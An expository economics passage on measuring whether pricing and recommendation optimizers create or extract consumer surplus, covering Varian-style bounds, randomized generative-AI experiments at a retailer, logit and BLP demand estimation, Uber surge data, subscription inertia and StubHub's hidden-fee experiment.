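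A rise in output does not prove that total surplus rose. Layson, in *Third-degree price discrimination under economies of scale*, distinguishes the effect of a change in total output from the waste that occurs when units go to buyers who value them less than others who go without. That waste can outweigh the gain from higher output. Suppose an item costs $10 to make and everyone pays $20. The seller then charges one group $28 and loses 10 buyers who value the item at $26, which destroys 10 × $16 = $160 of surplus. It charges another group $16 and gains 12 buyers who value the item at $17, which creates 12 × $7 = $84. Output rises by two units, but total surplus falls by $76.

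Varian's result also sets upper and lower bounds on the change in total surplus, as Cowan (2013) explains in *Welfare-increasing third-degree price discrimination*. The change is at most the old markup times the change in total output, here $10 × 2 = $20. It is at least the sum of each group's new markup times its change in output, here $18 × −10 + $6 × 12 = −$108. Total surplus could therefore have risen or fallen in this example. If the second figure is positive, total surplus must have risen.

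The clearest gains come from serving people who would otherwise get nothing. In slides for Google (2018), Varian gave the example of a drug that India would probably go without if the drug had to be sold there at the American price. He also warned that the counterfactual, in this case the quantity that would be sold at a single price, is hard to prove.

The test does not show whether consumer surplus rises or falls. Cowan identifies a family of demand curves for which separate prices always raise total surplus, even when consumers lose. In the Prague taxi simulations, moving from a single fare to personalized fares also raised total surplus but left riders worse off. The test also fails if buyers are mistaken, as they were with optimizer C. If some customers cost more to serve, charging them more can raise total surplus even when output falls.

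### What happens after the purchase

Prices and quantities cannot distinguish A from C, but buyers' later behavior might. People who bought something unsuitable should be more likely to return it, ask for a refund, complain, leave a low rating, cancel a subscription or shop elsewhere next time, although each of these signs can mislead.

The return rate depends on how easy it is to return an item. Each of C's new buyers paid $20 for an item worth $8, so returning it is worthwhile only if the postage and effort come to less than $12. If they come to more, the return rate is zero even though these buyers lost $120 in total. When returns are free, shoppers may order two sizes and send one back, so returns rise even though more people end up with clothes that fit.

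Refund and complaint counts depend partly on whether the company's assistant makes it easy to complain or exhausts people who try. They also depend on buyers noticing that something went wrong. A shopper who pays $25 for what others get for $20, or buys a warranty that duplicates one they already have, may never find out.

Only a minority of buyers leave ratings, and they judge a product against their expectations more than against the alternatives. Someone steered to a decent $40 kettle may give it five stars without knowing that a $25 one would have worked just as well.

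Repeat buying is much better evidence of value to the buyer for products like coffee, which people can judge by using them, than for a supplement whose effects nobody can feel. It is no use for a mattress, which people rarely replace. Few cancellations may mean that members are happy, that they have forgotten they are paying, or that canceling is hard, as the FTC alleged about Amazon Prime. Usage records can help, because someone who pays for months without using a service is probably getting little from it.

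The overall return rate can also hide bad purchases among the buyers the optimizer adds. Suppose 1,000 people buy without the optimizer and 5% return their purchase. The optimizer adds 20 buyers, of whom 20% return theirs. The overall return rate rises only from 5% to about 5.3%, which is easy to miss. Dividing the extra returns by the extra buyers (4 ÷ 20 = 20%) is more informative, but assumes that the optimizer has not changed what the other 1,000 do. For all these reasons, a clear rise in returns is much stronger evidence of bad purchases than a flat return rate is of good ones.

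### Seven experiments at one retailer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the best public example of these checks. It reports seven randomized experiments that a large cross-border shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business and kept prices the same for the treatment and control groups. One of the five authors worked for the platform at the time, and two others consulted for it.

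| Use of AI | Control group | AI group | Sample and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | Automatic reply that no service is available | Chatbot answers | 44,614 shoppers, two months |
| Search queries | Basic translation | AI interprets, refines and translates the query | 1.8 million shoppers, nine days per language |
| Product descriptions | Existing text, if any | AI text added above it | 4.8 million shoppers, one week per language |
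| Marketing push messages | About 2,000 messages written by staff | About 40% get one of 2.7 million AI variants | 13.7 million shoppers, one day analyzed |
| Titles of Google ads | Sellers' titles | AI-rewritten titles | 1.2 million products, 12 days |
| Disputed payments | Sellers, then human agents | Sellers, then an AI agent | About 30,000 shoppers, two months |
| Live chat | English-speaking agents | Same agents with AI translation | About 200,000 shoppers, one month |

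The researchers had detailed sales data for the first five. The table below shows percentage changes relative to the control group. Estimates in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Use of AI | Sales | Conversion rate | Spending per buyer | Return rate | Share of ratings that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | +16.3% | +21.7% | (−4.5%) | (+2.1%) | (+4.5%) |
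| Search queries | +2.9% | +1.2% | (+1.5%) | (−1.4%) | (+0.3%) |
| Product descriptions | +2.1% | +1.3% | (+0.8%) | −3.9% | (−0.4%) |
| Push messages | (+1.6%) | +3.0% | (−1.3%) | −11.4% | (−1.7%) |
| Google ad titles | (−4.5%) | (−2.3%) | (−2.3%) | no data | no data |

For the last two uses, the only estimates are the platform's own. Translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%, and the AI agent for disputed payments raised sellers' success rate in contesting customers' claims by 15%. The second result is good if the claims were false, but if some were valid, some of the platform's gain came from customers who were owed a refund. Rejecting valid claims would also make refund figures look better.

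The 16.3% effect comes from comparing a chatbot with no service. When the platform compared the chatbot with human agents, it found no significant difference in sales or conversion. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from answering shoppers' questions, whether a chatbot or a person answers them.

Prices did not change, so the extra revenue is not price extraction. It came mostly from additional buyers, so the main possible explanations are better matches between buyers and products, and mistaken purchases. Some sales may also have been taken from rivals or brought forward from later weeks, but Fang and colleagues could not check this.

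The evidence for better matching is strongest for search. Refining a query changes which products appear but not what anyone says about them, and shoppers in the AI group clicked on a larger share of the products they saw. Product descriptions also seem to help. In the English-language test, sales rose by 6.5% for products that had started with fewer than 50 words of text and did not change for the rest. Some people who would have bought anyway probably made better choices too, because the 3.9% fall in the return rate is too large to come from the extra buyers alone. They made up about 1.3% of all buyers, so even if none of them had returned anything, the rate would have fallen by only about 1.3%.

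The chatbot is harder to judge, although it had the largest effect on sales. Only 3,076 of the shoppers in that test bought anything, so the estimate for returns has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The buyers the chatbot added could have been about 75% more likely to return a purchase than its other customers without the test detecting it, assuming the chatbot did not change how often those other customers returned things. Fang and colleagues caution that some dissatisfied customers may keep their purchases because returns are costly. This matters because orders on the site are small, with the median buyer in the description test spending about $7.

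Fang and colleagues say they cannot separate information from persuasion with their data. They think better matching or communication most naturally explains the gains from search and translation, but that the chatbot, descriptions, push messages and ad titles could have worked by either informing or persuading buyers. They had no chat transcripts or data on repeat buying. A summary from Columbia Business School, where two of the authors work, more confidently attributes the gains to a better customer experience.

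Inexperienced shoppers responded most. Among people who had bought less in the previous 30 days, sales rose by 28% with the chatbot, 7% with refined search, 6% with AI descriptions and 21% with push messages. Among people who had bought more, none of the four had a significant effect. The less experienced group also spent 4 to 5% more per buyer in the search and description tests, a change that isn't visible in the overall averages.

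Fang and colleagues suggest that newcomers have more trouble finding and evaluating products, so they benefit more from help. But newcomers are also easier to mislead, because they have less experience to check a confident answer or a polished description against. Both explanations predict that the effects are larger for newcomers and shrink as people learn.

The two explanations imply different behavior after the purchase. If the AI informed newcomers, those who bought because of it should be about as satisfied as other new customers and as likely to come back. If it misled them, they should return more purchases or quietly stop buying. The platform could check this by comparing newcomers in the two groups over the following year. It could also give some newcomers accurate product facts before they buy and see whether the extra sales disappear.

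## Estimating demand and computing consumer surplus

The previous section's limits on consumer surplus don't hold when an optimizer changes what people want or what they can find, and every gain from better matching involves one of these changes. To value a better match in dollars, an assessor has to know how shoppers weigh price against a product's other features. For example, if an item improves and its price rises by $1, and just as many people choose it, the improvement is worth about $1 to them.

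### From choices to dollars

Economists usually start with a *discrete-choice model*, in which each shopper picks one option from a list that includes buying nothing (the *outside option*). The value of option *j* to a shopper is *Vj*, which is net of price and the same for everyone, plus a personal part that the analyst cannot see. Each shopper picks the option with the highest total. Each extra dollar of price lowers *Vj* by an amount *a*, the shoppers' price sensitivity, so dividing a change in *V* by *a* converts it into dollars.

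The simplest version, the *logit*, assumes a particular bell-shaped distribution for the personal parts. Two short formulas follow:

- share of shoppers choosing option j = exp(Vj) ÷ (sum of exp(V) over all options)
- expected consumer surplus per shopper = (1/a) × ln(sum of exp(Vj)) + a constant

The constant is unknown, but it cancels when the analyst compares two situations. The surplus formula, often called the log-sum, holds only for the logit (*Discrete Choice Modeling*, lecture slides).

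Suppose a lunch app sells a sandwich for $4 and a soup for $3. Let a = 0.5, with V = 0 for buying nothing and V = 1 for each product. An average shopper is then 1 ÷ 0.5 = $2 better off with either product than with nothing. Since exp(1) is 2.718, the sum is 1 + 2.718 + 2.718 = 6.436. About 42% of shoppers buy the sandwich, 42% buy the soup and 16% buy nothing. Surplus is ln(6.436) ÷ 0.5 = $3.72 per shopper, compared with a world that has neither product. It is more than $2 because people choose whichever option suits them best.

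An optimizer now learns which fillings each shopper likes, which makes the sandwich worth $1 more to everyone and raises its V from 1 to 1.5. Then the app raises the sandwich's price by $1, and its V falls back to 1.

| | Sandwich price | Share buying the sandwich | Surplus per shopper | Revenue per shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $4 | 42% | $3.72 | $2.96 |
| Better sandwich | $4 | 55% | $4.21 | $3.18 |
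| Better sandwich, higher price | $5 | 42% | $3.72 | $3.38 |
| Original sandwich, higher price | $5 | 31% | $3.36 | $3.06 |

With the better sandwich at the higher price, revenue is 14% above its starting level and shoppers are exactly as well off as before. In the demand model, a $1 increase on the original sandwich would have cut its share to 31%. The share stayed at 42%, so the new sandwich must be worth $1 more to shoppers. If the new fillings cost no more, the optimizer created 42 cents of surplus per shopper and the seller kept all of it. The simpler checks would have wrongly suggested price extraction, because the price rose while sales held steady, and the formula for the limits would have given a loss of 42 cents per shopper.

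This conclusion depends heavily on a. An analyst who thought a was 0.25 would calculate twice the dollar value for any given change in V.

### Why observed prices mislead

Sellers charge more for products that people like more, often for reasons missing from the analyst's data, such as style or reputation. This makes buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are, so the estimate of a is too low. Pricing software can make this worse by responding to demand within minutes. Suppose each $1 increase in price reduces a product's sales by 10 units a day. When the product is trending, it would sell 8 more units a day at the usual price, but the software raises the price by $1. An analyst who compares trending days with ordinary ones sees sales fall by only 2 units and concludes that shoppers hardly care about price.

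The usual remedy is an *instrument*, something that moves the price but is otherwise unrelated to how much people want the product. For example, a jump in the price of flour can be an instrument for the price of bread. The analyst uses only the part of the price variation that comes from the instrument.

Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, developed the method that most later work builds on. They studied nearly every car model sold in the United States from 1971 to 1990, or 2,217 models counting each model year separately. A car with many close rivals tends to sell for little more than it costs to make, so they used the features of competing cars as instruments for its price.

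Without instruments, the simple logit estimated a at 0.089 per $1,000 and implied that demand for 1,494 of the 2,217 models was inelastic, meaning that a 1% price increase would reduce sales by less than 1%. A profit-maximizing carmaker would already have raised the price of such a model, because it could earn more revenue from fewer cars. With instruments, a rose to 0.216 and only 22 models had inelastic demand. Using the uncorrected estimate would have overstated the dollar value of any change in V by a factor of 2.4.

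Instruments rest on assumptions that the data can't fully check. Berry and colleagues had to assume that a car's visible features, such as size and horsepower, are unrelated to its hidden quality, which they call a strong assumption. Berry and Haile (2016), in *Identification in Differentiated Products Markets*, nevertheless conclude that instruments for prices and quantities are essential, while the specific functional forms economists use for demand out of convenience are not.

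Randomized prices are the best instrument because they are set independently of quality and demand. If Instacart assigned its test prices at random, as it said, an analyst could estimate price sensitivity directly from its sales records, at least over the narrow range of prices it tried.

### Why tastes have to differ

The simple logit also makes odd predictions about what people switch to when a price rises. If a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes have the same market share, the model predicts that when BMW raises its prices, equal numbers of its buyers will switch to each. In reality, someone who gives up on a BMW is much more likely to buy the Mercedes.

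Berry and colleagues solved this by letting people differ in how much they care about size, power and fuel economy, and by letting price matter less to people with higher incomes. A computer simulates many buyers with different tastes and adds up their choices. For any spread of tastes, it finds how appealing each car must be on average for the simulated market shares to match the real ones. The researchers then choose the spread that leaves the cars' hidden quality as unrelated as possible to the instruments. In the resulting estimates, adding $1,000 to the price of a small Mazda 323 increases the market share of the similar Nissan Sentra by 0.7% and has almost no effect on the BMW 735i's share.

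To compute surplus in a model like this, the analyst can apply the log-sum formula to each simulated buyer and average the results. An improvement that raises V equally for two buyers is worth four times as many dollars to a buyer with a = 0.25 as to one with a = 1. Price tends to matter less to people with more money, so a total in dollars gives their gains more weight. An assessor should therefore also report results by income group where possible.

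Demand estimates can also replace missing cost data. Gandhi and Nevo (2021), in *Empirical Models of Demand and Supply in Differentiated Products Industries*, explain that an analyst who knows how buyers respond to prices, and assumes that each firm sets the most profitable price given its rivals' prices, can work out the markup. For a firm with one product, the best markup is the price divided by the elasticity, which is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. The BMW 735i sold for $37,490 in 1983 dollars and had an elasticity of 3.5, which gives a markup of about $10,700. The full calculation, which allows for BMW's other models, gave $10,975. (If rivals coordinate instead of competing, the same demand estimates imply different markups, which is the basis of conduct tests.)

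Allowing tastes to differ changes these figures a lot. In the simple logit with instruments, every car had a markup of roughly $4,600 to $4,800. Once tastes could differ, the 1990 estimates ranged from $801 for the Mazda to $10,975 for the BMW, which is far more plausible. But the estimates for a single car still depend on modeling choices. Across seven versions of the model, the BMW's markup ranged from $7,605 to $13,646.

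### Uber's rounded fares

Companies sometimes create nearly random prices by accident. *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) describes a case at Uber, where two of the five authors worked. When ride requests exceeded the supply of drivers, Uber multiplied its usual fare by a surge factor. Its software calculated this factor to many decimal places, but the app rounded it to one. A rider with a factor of 1.249 saw 1.2, and a rider with 1.251 saw 1.3, although conditions were practically identical. Between those two riders, the fare rose by 8.3% and the share of people who ordered a ride fell by about 3%, for an elasticity of roughly 0.36.

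The researchers measured such jumps across about 48 million *sessions*, times when someone opened the app and looked at UberX, the company's standard service. The sessions took place in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco in the first 24 weeks of 2015. Waiting times were about eight seconds shorter just above each jump, partly because fewer people ordered, so they adjusted for the difference. Most of the elasticities were between 0.4 and 0.6.

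They then calculated consumer surplus in slices. Riders who paid the usual fare spent $13.30 on average, and the researchers estimated that 104 million of their trips would still have taken place at 1.2 times the fare. Each of those trips was worth at least $2.66 more than the rider paid, which adds up to about $277 million. The next slice covered fares from 1.2 to 1.3 times the usual level, and so on up to 4.9. They repeated the process for riders who had paid surge fares. They estimated total surplus in the four cities for 2015 at $2.88 billion, with a standard error of $122 million, or about $1.57 for each dollar spent on rides at the usual fare.

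The estimates at the top of the price range rest on little data. Only 21% of sessions had any surge, and only 4% of those had a factor of 3 or more. Cohen and colleagues had no estimates above 4.9 times the usual fare, so they cautiously assumed that nobody would pay more. If they had assumed that riders kept responding as they did at the top of the range, the total would have been 34% higher, or nearly $3.9 billion. The difference is eight times the standard error, which doesn't include this kind of uncertainty. Other changes mattered less. For example, reweighting the high-surge sessions to resemble ordinary ones raised the estimate by about 10%.

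The $2.88 billion is the value of UberX as a whole, not of the software that sets its fares. It also reflects how riders respond in the moment, when their alternatives are fixed. That makes it suitable for estimating what riders would lose if Uber failed for a day, which the researchers put at about $18 million nationwide. If Uber closed for good, the daily loss would eventually shrink as riders found substitutes and other firms entered.

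### Where the calculation goes wrong

Most demand estimates cover a much narrower range of prices than Uber's. If the lunch app has never charged more than $1 above its starting prices, then $2.92 of the $3.72 in surplus comes from a willingness to pay higher prices that is assumed by the logit model, not observed. An assessor can trust the estimated effect of a 50-cent price change much more than the estimated value of having lunch available at all.

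The log-sum formula also gives a higher surplus whenever an option is added. If the app lists the same soup twice under different names, calculated surplus rises from $3.72 to $4.43, because the model gives each listing its own personal part, as if some shoppers would like one soup and dislike the other. A menu of 100 identical soups would have a calculated surplus of $11.22. Letting tastes differ reduces this problem but does not remove it, as long as each listing keeps its own independent personal part. An optimizer that pads a page with near-duplicates or sponsored products could therefore appear to benefit shoppers.

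Estimates can also be wrong when people don't see every option. Suppose half the app's shoppers see only the soup. An analyst who assumes every shopper sees both products will estimate V = 0 for the sandwich, which undervalues it by $2, and may conclude that the app is right to hide it. People who never see a cheaper alternative also appear insensitive to price, which makes the estimate of a too low and inflates every dollar figure. If an optimizer changes what people see, the assessor therefore needs records of what each shopper was shown.

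The options can also change. Berry and colleagues report that their model predicted the average fuel economy of new cars almost exactly in the two years after the 1973 rise in gas prices. Its predictions got worse from 1976, when carmakers began to introduce small, efficient models, because it held the features of the cars on sale fixed. A demand model fitted before an optimizer is introduced can fail in the same way once sellers redesign their products around the optimizer.

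A good safeguard is to compare the model's predictions with an experiment. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a discrete-choice model to the viewing of two million Netflix users. Its predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the shifts observed when recommendations were changed at random. But subscribers pay nothing extra for each title, so there is no price variation from which to estimate a. The researchers could calculate how much viewing the recommendations added, but declined to make precise claims about what they were worth to users.

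Like any measure based on willingness to pay, the log-sum formula counts mistaken purchases as gains. *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications* (McFadden, 2017) distinguishes *decision-utility*, which determines what people choose, from *experienced-utility*, which is how well the choice turns out for them. The formula uses decision-utility. If the app posted a flattering photo that made the sandwich seem $1 better, sales would rise as they did with the better fillings and the formula would again give $4.21, but shoppers would be slightly worse off than at the start. Correcting this requires separate evidence on how much of demand comes from mistakes.

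### What an outsider can reproduce

| Result | Data it requires | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and markups across a market, as with cars | Sales, prices and features of competing products, plus instruments | Yes, where someone publishes or sells the data |
| What buyers would switch to | The same data, ideally with a survey of second choices | Often |
| Demand at Uber's price jumps | Unrounded surge factors, and the fares that people turned down | No |
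| An optimizer's effect on surplus at one retailer | What each shopper saw, paid and bought, with and without it | Rarely, except through donated records or legal access |

An outsider can learn a lot about demand in a whole market from public data. Berry and colleagues used published car prices, sales and features, along with a government survey of household incomes. They had no data from carmakers on costs or individual buyers. Anyone with similar data can now run this type of model with PyBLP, a software package that Conlon and Gortmaker (2020) present in *Best Practices for Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP*.

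Surveys can add information that sales figures lack. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (2004), in *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data*, used data on car buyers' second choices to get good estimates of how people substitute between models. Berry and Haile (2022), in *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data*, show that records linking people's characteristics to their choices reduce the need for instruments, so donated browsing and purchase histories are more valuable than their small numbers might suggest.

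Lam and Liu (2017), in *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, estimated the value of Uber and Lyft in New York without either company's sponsorship. In the summer of 2016, they queried the companies' public data feeds about once a minute for fares and waiting times in 263 zones. They combined this data with public records of taxi trips and of Uber and Lyft pickups. The pickup records lacked destinations, so Lam and Liu also collected details of 75,704 trips from 443 drivers.

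The instrument for the fare in a neighborhood was the average surge in the places arriving cars had come from. High fares elsewhere reduced arrivals, which left fewer drivers available in the neighborhood. At the time, the apps set the surge factor before riders entered a destination, so demand in the neighborhood could not have affected fares elsewhere. Uber and Lyft later began asking for the destination first, which undermines the method for newer data.

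Lam and Liu found a consumer gain of 72 cents per dollar spent, less than half the $1.57 found in the Uber study. They attribute the difference partly to their model letting riders switch to taxis and public transit. But people who turned down a fare in the Uber study could also take a taxi, so this can't be the whole explanation. Lam and Liu covered one city, used a simple logit, assumed that everyone would still make the trip, and had to infer how many rides took place on each route. Outsiders can therefore estimate the benefit only roughly. Shapiro (2017), in *Density of Demand and the Benefit of Uber*, added data from traffic cameras.

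Outsiders also seldom know how many people considered buying but didn't. Suppose 1,000 people use the lunch app but an analyst assumes 2,000. With the same sales and the same a, the estimate of total surplus falls from about $3,700 to $2,200, while the estimated gain from a $1 improvement to the sandwich rises only from about $480 to $510. An outsider who has to guess the market size can therefore estimate the value of an optimizer's change more reliably than the value of the whole service.

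## Measuring how much of demand rests on mistakes

A demand model values each purchase by what the buyer was willing to pay, which is too much if the buyer overestimated the product's benefit. *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (Bar-Gill, 2019) describes two people who would each visit a gym at most once a month and would benefit equally from it. One knows this, but the other expects to go every week and is therefore willing to pay more for a membership.

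Mistakes about price have the same effect. In another of Bar-Gill's examples, a credit card with a $50 annual fee and a $25 late fee is worth $60 to a customer. The customer expects never to pay late, so he takes the card expecting to gain $10. He then pays late twice, which raises the total cost to $100, and he loses $40.

Bar-Gill points out that a seller who personalizes prices needs to know only how much each customer will pay, even if part of that amount rests on a mistake. Likewise, an optimizer trained on purchases will favor whatever predicts a sale. Sales records alone don't show whether a new gym member will use the gym or only expects to, and sellers have little incentive to collect data that would distinguish the two cases.

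Bar-Gill expects most mistakes to inflate demand, because sellers have good reason to correct the errors that reduce their sales and to leave the others alone. Competition limits this somewhat, since a rival may profit by correcting customers' mistakes.

Mistakes don't always reduce total surplus. A seller with market power charges a high price and sells too little, and buyers who overestimate the product partly offset this by buying more. Suppose a chat assistant persuades someone to pay $20 for an item that is worth $12 to them and costs $10 to supply. The buyer loses $8 and the seller gains $10, so total surplus rises by $2. If the seller can instead charge each customer their full willingness to pay, every buyer who overestimates the product pays more than it is worth to them, when they would have broken even without the mistake.

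### Which choices to trust

To measure informed valuation, an assessor needs a standard other than personal opinion about what people should buy. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes relying on people's choices, except those made when they misunderstood their options. Evidence of misunderstanding can come from research on attention and memory or from a simple test of what the person knew.

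They define a choice made under such conditions as a mistake if it contradicts what the person chooses under better conditions. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that the visitors want to be hit by a car, because they cross safely when they pay attention.

Where the remaining choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel accept that the answer is ambiguous. Suppose a shopper will pay up to $40 for a laptop warranty when the page opens with stories of breakdowns, but only $25 when it opens with typical repair costs. If the assessor has no reason to distrust either choice, buying the warranty for $30 leaves the shopper somewhere between $5 worse off and $10 better off. Now suppose a short quiz shows that shoppers who saw the breakdown stories wrongly believed the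 warranty covered spills. The assessor can discard the choices made on that page and conclude that the shopper loses $5.

One objection to measuring mistakes in demand is that it lets the analyst overrule the consumer. Sugden (2023) asks how satisfying preferences can be the standard for welfare if preferences vary with things that are irrelevant to welfare. According to Thoma (2020), Sugden complains that most attempts to solve this problem assume a rational agent with hidden preferences inside each person. An analyst who claims to know those preferences can dismiss almost anything the person does.

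Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives this criticism. It does not need hidden preferences, because every valuation must come from choices people make under some conditions. The analyst must also justify each exclusion with evidence, and critics can put the excluded choices back and see how much the result changes. In the warranty example, a critic who distrusts the quiz can go back to the wider range.

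This reply is convincing for mistakes of fact, such as what a warranty covers. It is weaker when people know the facts but want different things at different times, as when they use an app more than they had planned. Someone who decides on Monday to skip Friday's dessert and then orders it on Friday has made two conflicting choices. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that choices alone cannot show which one to trust.

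### Correcting consumer surplus

Once an assessor knows the size of a mistake, correcting the log-sum formula is easy. Let *bj* be the amount by which shoppers overestimate *Vj*, the value of option *j* net of price. Then:

corrected surplus per shopper = log-sum surplus − (1/a) × sum of (share choosing j × bj)

People choose according to what they believe, so the shares stay the same. Everyone who picks option *j* gets *bj*/*a* dollars less than they expected.

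In the lunch app example, where *a* is 0.5, a $1 improvement to the sandwich followed by a $1 price increase left its share at 42% and surplus at $3.72 per shopper. Suppose instead that the fillings were no better and a flattering photo only made the sandwich seem worth $1 more. Then *b* for the sandwich is 0.5 × $1 = 0.5, and the correction is (1/0.5) × 0.42 × 0.5 = $0.42. Surplus is therefore $3.30, although prices, sales and revenue are the same in both cases.

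| | Sandwich price | Share buying it | Surplus if the extra appeal is real | Surplus if it is an illusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, no extra appeal | $4 | 42% | $3.72 | $3.72 |
| Extra appeal | $4 | 55% | $4.21 | $3.66 |
| Extra appeal, higher price | $5 | 42% | $3.72 | $3.30 |
| Higher price, no extra appeal | $5 | 31% | $3.36 | $3.36 |

The photo and the higher price together cost shoppers 6 cents more than the higher price alone. The sandwich costs $5 either way, but the photo also leads some people to buy it when they would have been better off with the soup or with nothing.

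Most optimizers probably add both real and illusory appeal. If the price stays at $4, shoppers gain on average as long as more than about 11 cents of the extra dollar of appeal is real. If the price rises to $5, they lose unless all of it is real. An assessor can therefore rely on a rough estimate of the mistake only if the price stays at $4.

The correction should use the average mistake among buyers, which is usually larger than the average among all shoppers. Suppose the photo makes half the shoppers overvalue the sandwich by $2 and has no effect on the rest. The average mistake among all shoppers is still $1, but those who overvalue the sandwich are more likely to buy it, so the average among buyers is $1.28. At the $5 price, surplus is then $3.24 rather than $3.30.

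To find *b*, an assessor can remove the mistake and see which price change has the same effect on sales. If switching to an accurate photo cuts the sandwich's share from 42% to 31%, and raising the price by $1 on the original page does the same, the flattering photo made buyers overvalue the sandwich by about $1. Strictly, this measures the mistake among people who were close to not buying. The difficult part is removing the mistake without changing anything else that matters to the buyer.

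### Forcing an active choice

Most subscriptions renew automatically, so people who have stopped paying attention are still charged. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the customer usually has to enter the new details to keep the subscription. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used these card replacements to estimate how much revenue depends on people not making an active choice.

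The study used records from a payment-card network to examine ten large US services, including entertainment, home security and newspaper subscriptions. It followed about 635,000 subscriptions for two years, all from accounts whose cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. In an ordinary month, the share of the original subscribers still paying fell by about 2 percentage points. In the two months around a card replacement, it fell by about 8 points a month. Spending on groceries returned to its earlier level on the new cards, which suggests that people had not simply moved their spending to another card.

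Einav and colleagues used two models to interpret the drop. In both, the value of a service to a subscriber drifts from month to month. In the inattention model, subscribers cancel if they notice that the value has fallen below the price, but in most months they don't think about it. In the switching-cost model, they think about it every month but keep subscriptions worth less than the price because canceling takes effort. When the card is replaced, renewing takes the effort instead.

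The table shows results from a ten-year simulation of the inattention model. The figures for months exclude subscribers who would never have canceled within the ten years.

| Service | Chance that a subscriber pays attention in a given month | Average months subscribed | Average months with full attention | Extra revenue from inattention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 18% | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% |
| G | 50% | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% |
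| I | 4.5% | 54.7 | 3.9 | 116% |
| Average of all ten | 18% | 34.0 | 13.2 | 87% |

An 87% increase means that 47% of a service's revenue from these subscribers would be lost if they always paid attention (0.87 ÷ 1.87). For service B, the share is 70%. The switching-cost model gives a larger average increase of 120%.

The two models fit the data about equally well but have different implications for welfare. Revenue from inattention comes from mistakes. Someone who knowingly pays $10 to put off a tedious phone call has not made a mistake, although a company that makes canceling tedious on purpose still harms them. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, but they call the evidence circumstantial. They cite the few studies that compare the two causes directly, and a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

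A company could run an experiment to separate two reasons subscribers don't cancel, inattention and hassle. It could send some subscribers a reminder, give others a one-click way to cancel, give a third group both, and leave a fourth alone. The effect of the reminder on cancellations would show the role of inattention, and the effect of the one-click option would show the role of hassle.

Extra revenue can also exceed the loss to subscribers. If a forgotten $10 service is still worth $4 a month to someone, each extra month brings in $10 but leaves that person only $6 worse off. Some extra months may even be worth the price, because a subscriber's interest can recover. Of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months, about 20% later came back, whereas the revenue estimates treat every cancellation as permanent.

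The estimates also hold fixed who signs up. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment at a European newspaper in which people were less likely to subscribe if the offer renewed automatically. Consumers therefore partly anticipate their own inertia, and a service that stopped relying on it might attract more subscribers.

Inertia costs some subscribers more than others. The ratio of revenue with inertia to revenue without it was 75% larger among the 1.4% of cardholders who had taken out a cash advance, an expensive form of borrowing that often indicates limited financial knowledge.

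Forced choice does not correct for mistakes when choosing is itself a burden. Some people who valued their subscription may have let it lapse because they never got around to entering the new card number, and a simple count of cancellations would treat them as people who no longer wanted the service. The count could also err in the opposite direction, because some merchants may receive new card details automatically, so their subscribers never had to choose. When Einav and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated effect on revenue grew.

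### Showing the full price from the start

Companies can hide a price without hiding the product. StubHub, a ticket resale site, charges buyers a fee of about 15%. From January 2014, it included the fee in every price it displayed. For about ten days in August 2015, it hid the fee from half its US visitors until checkout and kept showing the other half full prices. Both groups saw the full price before paying. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the results for several million users.

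Visitors who saw the fee late spent almost 21% more. They were 14% more likely to buy something, and those who bought spent 5% more, partly because they chose seats closer to the stage. At least 28% of the extra revenue came from these more expensive choices, so an assessor who counted only extra buyers would have missed that share.

Click records suggest that the fee surprised people. The group with hidden fees was 19% more likely to select a ticket, but only 18.5% of those who reached checkout bought one, compared with 33.4% in the other group. Fewer than a quarter of the people who learned of the fee at checkout went back to look for something cheaper.

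Experience with StubHub reduced the effect only a little. Hiding the fee raised spending by 22% among new visitors and by 15% among people who had visited at least ten times. Buyers who saw the fee late were also slightly more likely to return over the following year, so a problem would not have shown up in repeat business.

About 17% of what the group with hidden fees spent depended on hiding them (0.21 ÷ 1.21). The loss to buyers is probably much smaller. Suppose a shopper would have refused a ticket if the first page had shown the full $115 price, but selects it at $100 and then pays the $15 fee. If they chose as though there were no fee, the ticket is worth at least $100 to them, so they lose at most $15 while adding $115 to revenue.

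People who trade up lose even less. A shopper who would have bought an $87 ticket with a $13 fee might pick a $100 ticket with a $15 fee when the fees are hidden. They thought the better seat cost $13 more, but it cost $15 more, so they lose at most $2. These limits assume the fee stays the same, however. If hiding a fee makes shoppers less sensitive to it, the site can charge everyone a larger one.

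The 17% may also overstate the share of sales that were mistakes. Ticketmaster and other sites hid their fees at the time, so some shoppers may have left StubHub because they wrongly thought other sites were cheaper. But the notices that StubHub's prices included all fees could have kept some shoppers from leaving, by making the site seem more trustworthy.

Another difficulty is that hidden fees could have led people to buy sooner, leaving fewer good tickets for the other group. An earlier StubHub experiment avoids this problem because it randomized soccer matches instead of visitors. In 2012, when the site normally hid its fees, it displayed full prices for 33 of 99 matches. Shoppers were 12 to 13% less likely to buy tickets for those matches, though this estimate is much less certain because there were so few matches.

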